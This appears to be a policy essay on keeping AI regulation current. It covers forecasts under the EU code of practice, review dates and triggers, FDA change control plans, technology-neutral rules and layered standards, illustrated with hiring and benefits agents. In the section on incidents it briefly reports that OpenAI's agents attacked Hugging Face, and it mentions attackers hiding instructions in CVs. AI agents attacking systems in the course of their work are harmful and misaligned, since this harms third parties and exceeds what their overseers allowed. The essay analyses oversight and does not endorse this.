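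A company may sometimes gain from forecasting dates that are too early. Investors like to hear that a breakthrough is near, and an established developer might welcome strict rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. These motives apply more to public statements than to confidential ones, so in the frameworks it receives, the AI Office should probably worry more about dates that are too late.

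Legal liability is another reason for caution. Suppose a developer reports a 60% chance that its next model will be able to hack into hospitals, releases the model with safeguards, and someone gets around them. The victims' lawyers would want to use that forecast as evidence. The code's recitals partly address this concern. The AI Office has to treat information about future developments as subject to change, and EU confidentiality rules protect what companies submit. Under recital (j), reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but no recital gives forecasts the same protection.

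Developers' fear of being penalised for a wrong forecast has probably grown since the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. An honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not misleading, but cautious lawyers may still prefer a range so wide that it cannot be wrong.

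### Scores, outsiders and legal protection

One remedy is to score each company's forecasts. The Brier score, introduced earlier, has the useful property that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting what they really believe. Take the company that believes 70% and says 5%. Its expected score is:

0.7 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.05 − 0)² ≈ 0.63

If the company had answered 70%, its expected score would have been 0.21, so lying triples the expected penalty. Whether that deters the company depends on how the score is used, because a bad score that nobody sees will not outweigh the cost of better security. A regulator could attach a modest consequence, such as more frequent outside testing for companies whose predicted dates are repeatedly too late.

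Scoring these forecasts presents two difficulties. First, the scorekeeper must know which company gave which answer, so the pooled results can be anonymous only to the public. Second, a developer can influence the outcome. It can test its model half-heartedly and declare that the model has not exceeded the tier, which makes a forecast of a later date look accurate. An outside tester would therefore have to decide whether the event has happened. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that makes a broader version of this point. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

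Outside forecasters would have less to gain than developers from predicting a late date. But they also have less information, and one forecast of AI progress by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel looked too low within months. The AI Office could give a few outside forecasters the training schedules and early results in confidence, ask them the same questions it asks developers, and investigate where the answers differ. METR's investigation at Anthropic, despite its redactions, shows that a company will sometimes give outsiders access.

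Legal protection for forecasts would have to be limited. A new recital, modelled on recital (j), could state that an honest forecast is not an admission that a model is dangerous or that its safeguards are inadequate. A recital in a voluntary code would not bind a court hearing a damages claim, so full protection would need legislation. The protection should not cover a company that hides test results it already has, because the company would then be safest making its forecast as uninformative as possible.

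Employees may know that a forecast is dishonest before outsiders do. The code leaves the EU's whistleblower directive in force, and Anthropic lists whistleblower protection as one reason it endorsed California's SB 53. An engineer who has seen a model complete nine of the ten steps could tell the AI Office that the company's own staff don't believe its official forecast of three years. This would probably expose a flagrant case sooner than scoring, which can't be done until the forecast date.

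### Models, companies and products outside the duty

Signatories estimate when they will "have" a model above the tier, which on a natural reading includes models they use only internally. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research may have no clear duty to report that the model is above the tier. METR's template has a separate section for risk reports on internal use, which would fill much of this gap if companies adopted it.

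Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all important developers, are absent from the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed the safety chapter and so accepted the forecasting measure. Non-signatories must still comply with the law if their models pose systemic risk in the EU, but they can show compliance in other ways. GovAI notes that the code informs how the Commission judges those alternatives, so the Commission could ask a non-signatory why its framework contains no timeline. A pooled forecast from signatories would have to rely on competitors' estimates of Meta's and DeepSeek's progress.

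The code's largest omission is high-impact uses. Recital (b) limits the safety chapter to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems as such. If a hiring tool is built on such a model, the model's developer may have to estimate when a later model will be able to attack computer networks, but not when one will be good enough for employers to stop reading applications. The vendor that builds the tool has no forecasting duty under the code.

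For a benefits agent, that vendor's plans may matter more than any forecast of the underlying model. The vendor knows whether next year's version will be able to stop payments by itself and how many claims it expects each office to process. A benefits office could ask in its contract for the vendor to disclose both and give a few months' notice before either changes. The office would then have time to hire reviewers before the number of unread decisions rises.

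## Review dates, triggers and changes approved in advance

Advance notice of a change to a product helps only if somebody must then reassess the product. Drafters can provide for this in three ways. A fixed review date makes a committee or company reconsider a rule or a product after a set time, whether or not anything has changed. A trigger point is a measurable event, fixed in advance, that starts a new assessment or duty. A plan approved in advance describes the changes a vendor expects to make and how it will test them, and lets the vendor make those changes without asking again. For the hiring tool, a regulator could require a review every January, a review whenever the tool gains access to the web, or a plan that lets the vendor retrain the scoring model on new CVs as long as its accuracy does not fall.

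### Reviews on a fixed date

ISO's members review each international standard at least every five years and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If they wait the full five years and then vote for a revision that takes 36 months, the old text stays in use for about eight years. If the original also took 36 months to write, the replacement arrives about eleven years after the original proposal.

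NIST has no fixed schedule for revising its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks that is used well beyond the United States. It published version 1.0 in February 2014, version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, OpenAI released every GPT model from the first to GPT-4.

The EU AI Act has a faster cycle. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to check once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices need amending, and to evaluate the Act more broadly every four years. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override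 it.

Only Parliament and the Council can change the prohibitions. In July 2026, about two years after adopting the Act, they added a ban on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mention the duty to keep the prohibitions under review, but give the widespread use of such systems as the reason for the change. An annual review can therefore keep a subject on the agenda, but in this case legislators added a new rule only after the harm was visible.

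### Late standards and a moving start date

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards explaining the high-risk duties in detail by 30 April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council name the delayed standards, along with late preparations in member states, as a reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

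The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool would have begun. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This is a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI in products, for which the duties were due to begin in August 2027.

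Under the trigger the Commission originally proposed, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. Legislators preferred a fixed date that companies could plan around. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time.

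GPT-4 had been out for two months when the Commission requested the standards. By late 2026, OpenAI had released three more generations: o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the next one takes 13 months, as the last did, it will arrive in October 2027, and OpenAI will have released four generations between the request and the start of the duties. During the 16-month postponement alone, the time horizon on software tasks would grow 5.6-fold at the slowest of METR's growth rates and 45-fold at the fastest.

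The extra time could improve the standards if the committees use it to write tests for agents. Otherwise, the delay could mean that texts written about classifiers are older when they first apply.

### Trigger points in the European code

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European code of practice choose their own trigger points and justify them in their frameworks. Under Measure 1.2, reaching a trigger point starts a "lighter-touch" evaluation, such as an automated test, which does not have to meet the code's full testing requirements. Samwald and colleagues suggest six ways to define trigger points. The ones in the table are invented.

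| Defined by | Possible trigger point | Change it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months since the last test | Many small improvements |
| Training compute | A doubling since the last test | A larger training run |
| Development stage | The end of pre-training | Abilities present before fine-tuning starts |
| User access | Opening a trial to the public | More attempts at misuse |
| Inference compute | A tenfold rise in the limit per answer | Longer reasoning |
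| Affordances (what a model's surroundings let it do) | First access to a web browser | The move from writing text to acting |

If the quick test gives a worrying result, the company has to test more widely or deeply, or repeat its full risk assessment. This lets the company test often without repeating the full assessment each time.

The full assessment has its own triggers. Before releasing a model, each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Examples in the measure include further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the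 new assessment before releasing the change. These triggers cover most of the improvements that a compute threshold misses.

The code also sets two fixed review intervals. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a stronger model will replace the current one within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Under Measure 1.3, they reassess the framework itself every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. They must check whether their procedures suit both their current models and how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months.

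At METR's growth rates, a company whose procedures suit a model with a two-hour time horizon would have to ask whether they would also suit one with a horizon of seven hours, or even 34. An ordinary annual review would omit this question because it covers only the past year.

The company decides whether a change is "material" and whether its grounds are "reasonable", which weakens these triggers. It also chooses the trigger points, and could set them so far apart that a model rarely reaches one. The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks, so it could at least compare the points different companies chose and ask about any that look unusually lax.

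### Incidents and monitoring after release

A serious incident is the most obvious trigger. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

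Near misses and incidents involving a similar model can also trigger a reassessment. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, another signatory with similar agents could have had reason to update its Model Report without waiting for an accident of its own.

The AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the hiring agent systematically rejected older applicants, that could qualify. But each applicant sees only her own rejection, so there may be no single event to report.

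Medical regulators have already encountered this problem. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because such a loss is not a reportable event. For example, a scanner that misses slightly more tumours every month may never cause an incident that anyone recognises.

Post-market monitoring is meant to fill this gap. The AI Act defines it as everything providers do to collect and review experience of their systems in use, so that they can correct problems quickly. For models, the code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, and checks of reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Signatories must generally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version and to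 the version with the fewest safeguards, and must make their best efforts to collect information that improves their forecasts of when they will reach the next risk tier.

An employer could use monitoring to trigger a full review by having recruiters redo a random sample of 1,000 of the agent's decisions every month. If the normal error rate is 1%, a typical sample contains ten errors. The employer has to choose how many errors trigger the review.

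| Review starts at | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of noticing a rise to 2% | Chance of noticing a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 errors | 0.2% | 44% | 97% |
| More than 15 errors | 5% | 84% | Over 99% |

With the higher limit, false alarms come about once in 50 years, but the first sample after the error rate doubles will probably not reveal the change. With the lower limit, the employer will probably notice the doubling within a month but will also carry out an unnecessary review about every 20 months. Those extra reviews seem justified for decisions about people's jobs.

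### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The FDA assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works for a hip joint but not for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019, the agency proposed letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans, which are optional, a legal basis in 2022. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

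Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, describe the procedure. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. It has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach.
2. The modification protocol sets out, for each change, how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It also fixes the pass mark in advance.
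3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

The FDA reviews the plan and may ask for revisions. If it cannot agree on a plan with the manufacturer, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. If the plan is authorised with the device, the manufacturer can make a change listed in the plan, run the agreed tests and, if the device passes, release the update and record it in its own files. The FDA recommends telling users what has changed.

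Paulsen and colleagues give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, making it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy. It releases the new version without a new application. The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention this, and it could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

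The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that a manufacturer can test, and every change must stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. Competitors who seek clearance by comparing their product with an existing device must use the version the FDA cleared, not one later updated under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small losses in performance could gradually lower the standard.

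### A plan in use

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how large a pre-approved change can be. The first version examined only CT scans. The second added a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and also used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Its maker had agreed in the plan that the new version could be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one, even at the unfavourable end of the statistical uncertainty.

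In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients. The new version recognised the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These differences are too small to show that the new version is better, but it met the condition of not being much worse. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. They also reused the patients from the first version's main study, so the result is weaker evidence of how the new version would perform in new hospitals than a test on new patients would be.

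A plan can thus allow a new network design and new inputs if the output and its use stay the same. How well this works depends on the pass mark. A margin of ten points is generous for a test that finds fewer than half of the cases. If a maker compared each update only with the one before, three updates could in principle lose almost 30 points. Comparing every version with the one originally authorised prevents the losses from adding up in this way.

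Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study that found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, partly because the public records are unreliable. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found that the FDA's database and its device summaries did not match for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans.

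More than four-fifths of new AI devices had no plan by either count. Use of these plans is growing in radiology, where the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 devices in 2025. But according to the preprint, no public summary described continuous monitoring or a specific drop in accuracy that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers have mostly planned the updates they want to make, and the public cannot tell whether they have also planned for a device that gets worse on its own.

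### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Article 43(4) requires a provider to repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) expressly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

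The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before anyone can rely on it, but the vendor of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own product and writes its own list of planned changes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed such a list must be. A vendor could write that it "may add automated communication with applicants" and later claim that it had planned the agent. The vendor would still have to meet the high-risk requirements, but it could argue that it did not need a new assessment. A harmonised standard could prevent this by adopting the FDA's rule that each planned change must be specific and have a test with a pass mark.

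In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change control plans to the EU's medical device rules as well. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the current rules, the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, even when patients and clinical practice change.

### Which device would catch the hiring agent

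Suppose the vendor assesses its scoring model in January 2028, soon after the high-risk duties begin, using a standard published in 2027. In February 2030 it replaces the model with the agent and removes the recruiter.

| Device | What happens | Does it catch the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO's five-year review | Members reconsider the standard by 2032 | Late, and only if they know how vendors have changed such tools |
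| The Commission's annual review | Officials check the list of high-risk uses | No, because hiring tools are already on it |
| Annual review of the product | An auditor examines the tool in January 2031 | Yes, after eleven months of rejections |
| The code's triggers | The developer of the underlying model reassesses that model if its use changes materially | Probably not, because the vendor has no duties under the code |
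| Incident report | Somebody notices a pattern of unlawful rejections | Only after the harm |
| Trigger on tools or autonomy | The vendor gives the tool web access or removes the recruiter | Yes, before release if the rule requires it |
| Approved change plan | The vendor finds no such change in its plan | Yes, before release |

The last two both work, but they treat unlisted changes differently. A trigger catches only the changes the drafters thought to list. If the drafters in 2027 had listed web access but not automatic rejections, the vendor could have removed the recruiter without a review. A change plan lists the changes the vendor may make, and any other change that could affect safety or compliance needs a new assessment, even if the drafters didn't foresee it.

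The conversion would probably be a substantial modification under the AI Act's definition. The purpose remains the same, but removing the recruiter affects human oversight, which is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. An employer that converted the tool itself would take on the provider's duties under Article 25. In both cases, the company that wants to sell or use the agent first decides whether the definition applies, so an authority would need to detect a wrong decision from outside the company.

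### Too many reviews, or the wrong ones

Frequent reviews can become a formality. A company with two leading models on the market may have to write four Model Report updates and one framework assessment a year, and trigger points can add more. Anthropic's three-month interval left too little time to improve its tests. A company that short of time may meet its deadlines by repeating old tests, which provide little new information.

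Making most reviews small is better than reviewing less often, which leaves more time for unnoticed changes. The code allows companies to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and it uses quick tests to determine when a full assessment is necessary. An ISO committee could similarly ask its members once a year whether any of four or five named assumptions in the standard, such as "a person reads every rejection", had failed, and open the full text for review only if one had.

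Choosing the wrong measure is harder to correct because a trigger that never goes off looks like evidence of safety. In the benefits office, staff corrections fell while uncaught errors rose, so a trigger set on a rise in corrections would never have gone off. A trigger set only on training compute would miss new tools and longer reasoning. Using several measures helps, as long as at least one measures results, for example by checking a random sample of decisions, rather than the effort put into the model or the work of its reviewers.

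Change plans have the opposite problem because they block unforeseen changes, including useful ones. Freyer and colleagues argue that plans cover only what a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies for approval, which is often not enough for innovative medical AI. They give the example of an agent that searches a medical database, whose answers can change when researchers publish new papers, even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. The hiring agent's answers can change in the same way, because the websites it reads about applicants change every day.

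An unforeseen change as large as replacing a scoring model with an agent should get a full assessment. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that the FDA's plans likewise do not give blanket permission for new uses or unrestricted model replacement. For smaller changes, a shorter procedure would make vendors less likely to freeze their products or describe every update as minor. Freyer and colleagues want European guidance to define which evidence, monitoring and triggers should apply to software changes outside an agreed plan.

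The hiring vendor is most likely to be surprised by a change that someone else makes. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company can replace the model behind the same online service, and the agent may start to judge applicants differently overnight. The vendor can ask in its contract for a fixed version of the model and for notice before the developer withdraws it. Its plan can then list "a new version of the underlying model" as a change, and require the agent to decide a set of past applications again and reach a pass mark before the vendor switches.

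## Technology-neutral wording and layered standards

Triggers and change plans rely on lists of particular changes. Drafters can also try to avoid such lists by writing a technology-neutral rule, which sets a result or a duty without naming a technique and leaves each company to decide how to meet it. An emissions trading scheme, for instance, limits tonnes of carbon dioxide without specifying how a factory must cut them. For the hiring tool, a neutral rule would forbid unfair rejections, whether a scoring model or an agent makes them.

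The argument for technology-neutral wording is that a rule stating only a duty, such as not to discriminate or injure, should last longer, because such duties change more slowly than techniques do. EU legislators have favoured this principle since the late 1990s. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, notes that they first put it into law for telecommunications in 2002, and that those rules largely remained workable as networks changed. But many AI systems have no single obvious purpose, unlike telephone networks, which exist to carry messages.

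Ojanen judges whether the AI Act will last by the openness of its scope, its capacity to anticipate risks, and its enforcement. The argument for technology-neutral wording rests on a corresponding assumption about each: that the wording covers new systems, that harm depends more on what people use a system for than on how it works, and that somebody will work out what the duty requires of each new technique.

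### Neutral wording and vague wording

Drafters usually keep rules technology-neutral by using general terms, but a rule can give a number without naming a technique. The three rules in this table are invented.

| Rule for a hiring tool | With the scoring model | After the change to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The score must be within five points of an expert's for 95% of CVs | An auditor can test it | Nothing to test, because the agent gives no score |
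| The tool must be appropriately accurate | The vendor decides what is appropriate | The vendor still decides |
| An independent recruiter must agree with at least 98% of rejections | An auditor can test it | An auditor can test it in the same way |

The last rule still applies after the change because it measures a result that matters to applicants. Checking it takes more work, since a recruiter has to read a sample of applications, and recruiters will disagree about some of them. The rule also covers only the harm it mentions.

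A technology-neutral rule can be precise only if it applies to something measurable. Regulators can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, but fairness and human oversight have no agreed unit. Legislators therefore tend to write requirements for them in general terms and leave others to set any numerical limits.

### How general-purpose models broke the 2021 proposal

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it called the framework "future-proof". The draft classified systems by intended purpose, defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This classification was technology-neutral, but it relied on every provider being able to say what its product was for. A company that trains a large language model cannot easily do so, because customers may use the model to rank CVs, write essays or find faults in software, and the company may not know which.

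According to Ojanen, the original proposal did not consider such models. Legislators were still arguing over how broadly to define AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Council and much of the industry wanted a narrow definition based on machine learning, for legal certainty. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the broad definition violated technology neutrality because it covered simple systems that raised no new concerns. The broad definition prevailed, and Ojanen counters that singling out machine learning would itself have been technology-specific.

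A broad definition brought language models within the Act's scope, but their developers had hardly any duties because duties depended on a system's purpose. Legislators therefore considered rules for the models themselves. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Several industry associations made the same objection.

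The compromise has two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give instructions to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law. Only the last two duties apply to open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk also have the heavier duties in Article 55, described earlier.

Ojanen concedes that the critics were partly right about neutrality, but argues that without these provisions the Act would have been severely outdated before it applied. On this view, a law's survival depends on whether its provisions widen or narrow its scope as technology changes. The argument about scope is persuasive, though "severely outdated" is a little too strong. Without the new chapter, a hiring tool built on a language model would still have been high-risk because of its use, but the company that trained the model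 would have had no duties, even though it is often the only one able to correct the model's faults. The chapter widened the Act's scope, but it also introduced the compute threshold, which someone has to keep up to date.

### Whether the amended Act covers agents

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. An AI agent fits this definition. If a vendor sells the agent for use in hiring, the Act also classifies it as high-risk.

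A general office assistant is a harder case. Suppose an employer buys an agent to manage calendars and email, and a manager later asks it to pick the best 20 of 300 applicants. The agent's provider never described it as a hiring tool. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That single request may therefore have made the employer a provider, and the manager is unlikely to know it.

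Legal opinion is divided on whether this is enough. The three governments' 2023 position implies that it is, because strict rules apply to an agent as soon as someone uses it in a listed field. Ojanen is more doubtful, because agents may pose risks that cut across fields while the Act's list of high-risk areas is fixed. Ojanen also finds the Act's risk management too reactive. Providers must deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks and otherwise rely on monitoring after release, but the Act does not require them to forecast. The binding rules for high-risk systems therefore call for less foresight than the voluntary code for general-purpose models.

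Even when the Act clearly applies, its requirements can conflict. In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026), Ignacio Cofone points out that Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, while Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not settle what to do when people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. The benefits agent in the earlier example had half the old tool's error rate, but staff could read only a fifth of its decisions. A lawyer could describe it as an improvement under Article 15 but a failure under Article 14.

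The Act therefore covers most agents in high-impact uses but gives little indication of what they must do. Similarly, British data protection law applies to agents without amendment, but the country's data protection regulator still has to work out how. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a six-week call for evidence on agents in October, including on automated decisions, accountability and data security.

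### Stable principles above, changing detail below

Layering is meant to make standards both durable and precise. Drafters put duties that should last in an upper document, such as a law or a general standard, and put tests, numbers and examples in lower documents that a smaller group can revise more quickly.

American employment law shows what can go wrong. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities by race, sex and other protected characteristics. It does not define a disparity or a fair test. Federal agencies supplied that detail in guidelines in 1978, which Cofone notes they wrote for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. A well-known part is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most favoured group's rate. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 38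 of 100 women, the ratio is:

38% ÷ 50% = 76%

The result is below 80%, so the employer should expect questions. An auditor can still do this calculation for a hiring agent. But if the agent interviewed equal shares of men and women, the ratio would be 100% even if it asked only the women about childcare.

The upper layer is more than sixty years old and applies to the agent as written. The lower layer, which was meant to be easier to revise, still dates from 1978. According to Cofone, neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools. Putting detail in a separate document makes revision possible, but someone also needs to be given the task, the money and a deadline.

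A newer example is EN 304 223, a security standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes it as 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to retirement. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* lists the documents below it: an earlier technical specification, a guidance document and a method for assessing conformity that is still in development. Another report will apply the principles to generative AI. If attackers find a new way to hide instructions in a CV, ETSI can revise the guidance without changing the principles. The drawback is that the European standard has more authority than the documents below it, so organizations may be more likely to ignore the most current advice.

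Layered standards also add paperwork. CEPA, a think tank, notes that ISO's general standard for managing AI and the new European one overlap, but neither can replace the other. It expects companies to adopt both, and thinks small vendors may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

### What standards bodies do well

In their study of fairness standards for language models, Roberts and Ziosi distinguish between standards, which guide rules and processes, and specifications, which prescribe detailed technical requirements. A standard that gives a shipping container's dimensions and required strength is enough to build and test one. A standard for advanced AI may require developers to evaluate a model for bias, but someone still has to write the bias test.

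Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should not write those tests, because the bodies need consensus and researchers do not yet agree on how to measure fairness in generated text. Disagreements within these bodies are also supposed to be technical, while fairness involves moral and legal choices that differ between countries. One interviewee warned that a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. Another standards document avoids the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

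They reject two more radical solutions. The first is for newer organisations to displace the traditional bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did when ISO tried to write standards for the internet. But companies had to agree on internet protocols or their machines could not communicate. They have no such reason to join in on a standard that limits harm to other people, and governments already know how to use the traditional bodies to apply pressure. The second is for the traditional bodies to use their fast-track routes more, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

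Roberts and Ziosi prefer that standards bodies write management and process standards for well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems and rely on more agile organisations for "leading-edge" tests. Such organisations include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. MLCommons already has a formal link to the ISO/IEC committee, but the institutes' links appeared weak.

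Fairness is an unusually hard case, and Roberts and Ziosi warn against generalising from it. Engineers from different countries can find it easier to agree that nobody should steal a model's parameters than to agree on what counts as a fair shortlist. Standards bodies may therefore be able to go into more detail on security, as ETSI is trying to do.

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, fits the proposed division. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. EN 18286 covers quality management, so following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only. A vendor of hiring systems can use it to organise testing and record-keeping, but still has no presumption that its system's accuracy or human oversight is adequate.

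According to Eversheds Sutherland, the European Commission proposed reforms in October 2026 to cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four and to make more use of alternative technical specifications. Four years is still a long time in AI, as OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years before the proposal. The alternative specifications may therefore matter more for AI than the two years saved.

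### Berkeley's ten-year test

Drafters of layered standards need a way to decide what belongs in each layer. Barrett and colleagues devised one in 2022 while advising NIST on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers and users. They recommended including guidance in the first version only if, among other criteria, it was "future-proof enough to be used appropriately over the next 10 years". Guidance also had to be separable, so that removing one part would not harm the rest. They listed guidance that did not meet the criteria for later versions or supplementary documents.

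Ten years was a demanding test, twice ISO's review interval. One duty that passed was to look for ways people could misuse a system. Developers should do this at every major stage of the system's life and repeat it at key milestones or regular intervals, for example once a year. For current attack methods, the guidance refers readers to outside catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which their owners can add to at any time.

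Barrett and colleagues deferred guidance on general-purpose AI and proposed a separate profile for it, a supplement that applies the framework to one kind of technology. They also deferred ways to measure how general a system is and how far it could improve itself. Berkeley researchers later wrote the general-purpose profile, updated it in 2025, and added one for AI agents in February 2026. They could address agents in a new supplement while leaving the older advice in place.

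The duty to look for misuse has remained relevant so far. A team could apply it to the hiring agent today, even though the examples beside it come from GPT-2 and GPT-3. But less than half of the ten years has passed, and the guidance is voluntary, so companies may not follow the duty even if it still makes sense. NIST itself uses a similar structure. It released the main framework in January 2023 and puts more detailed advice in a companion Playbook that it updates periodically.

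Formal standards for agents are at an earlier stage. Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, is being updated to include terms for advanced AI. Companies have moved faster on standards that let agents work with each other's tools. OpenAI supports an industry foundation for this purpose and argues that without common conventions, agents will develop into incompatible systems.

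Roberts and Ziosi saw little demand for standards that connect AI systems, because AI did not need an equivalent of the common railway gauge. That view is now partly out of date. Agents have to connect to browsers, databases and one another, so their makers have a commercial reason to agree on standards. OpenAI also expects open standards to make agents safer. But a standard for how the hiring agent opens an applicant's file does not limit how often it may wrongly reject applicants.

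### When companies supply the meaning

The main objection to neutral wording is that it can let companies write the standards by which their own systems are judged. Cofone argues that when a law requires "appropriate" accuracy and no public body defines the term, each provider has to choose a meaning to certify its own product. If a dispute reaches court, the provider's documents may contain the only definition available.

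Cofone gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with parents from immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the authority forced a correction. A published limit on errors might have helped, but only if someone had independently checked a sample of the accusations.

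Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left the definition of "high-impact" systems and the main duties to later regulations. Critics from industry, labour and civil society complained that they could not judge rules that had not been written. The bill died in 2025.

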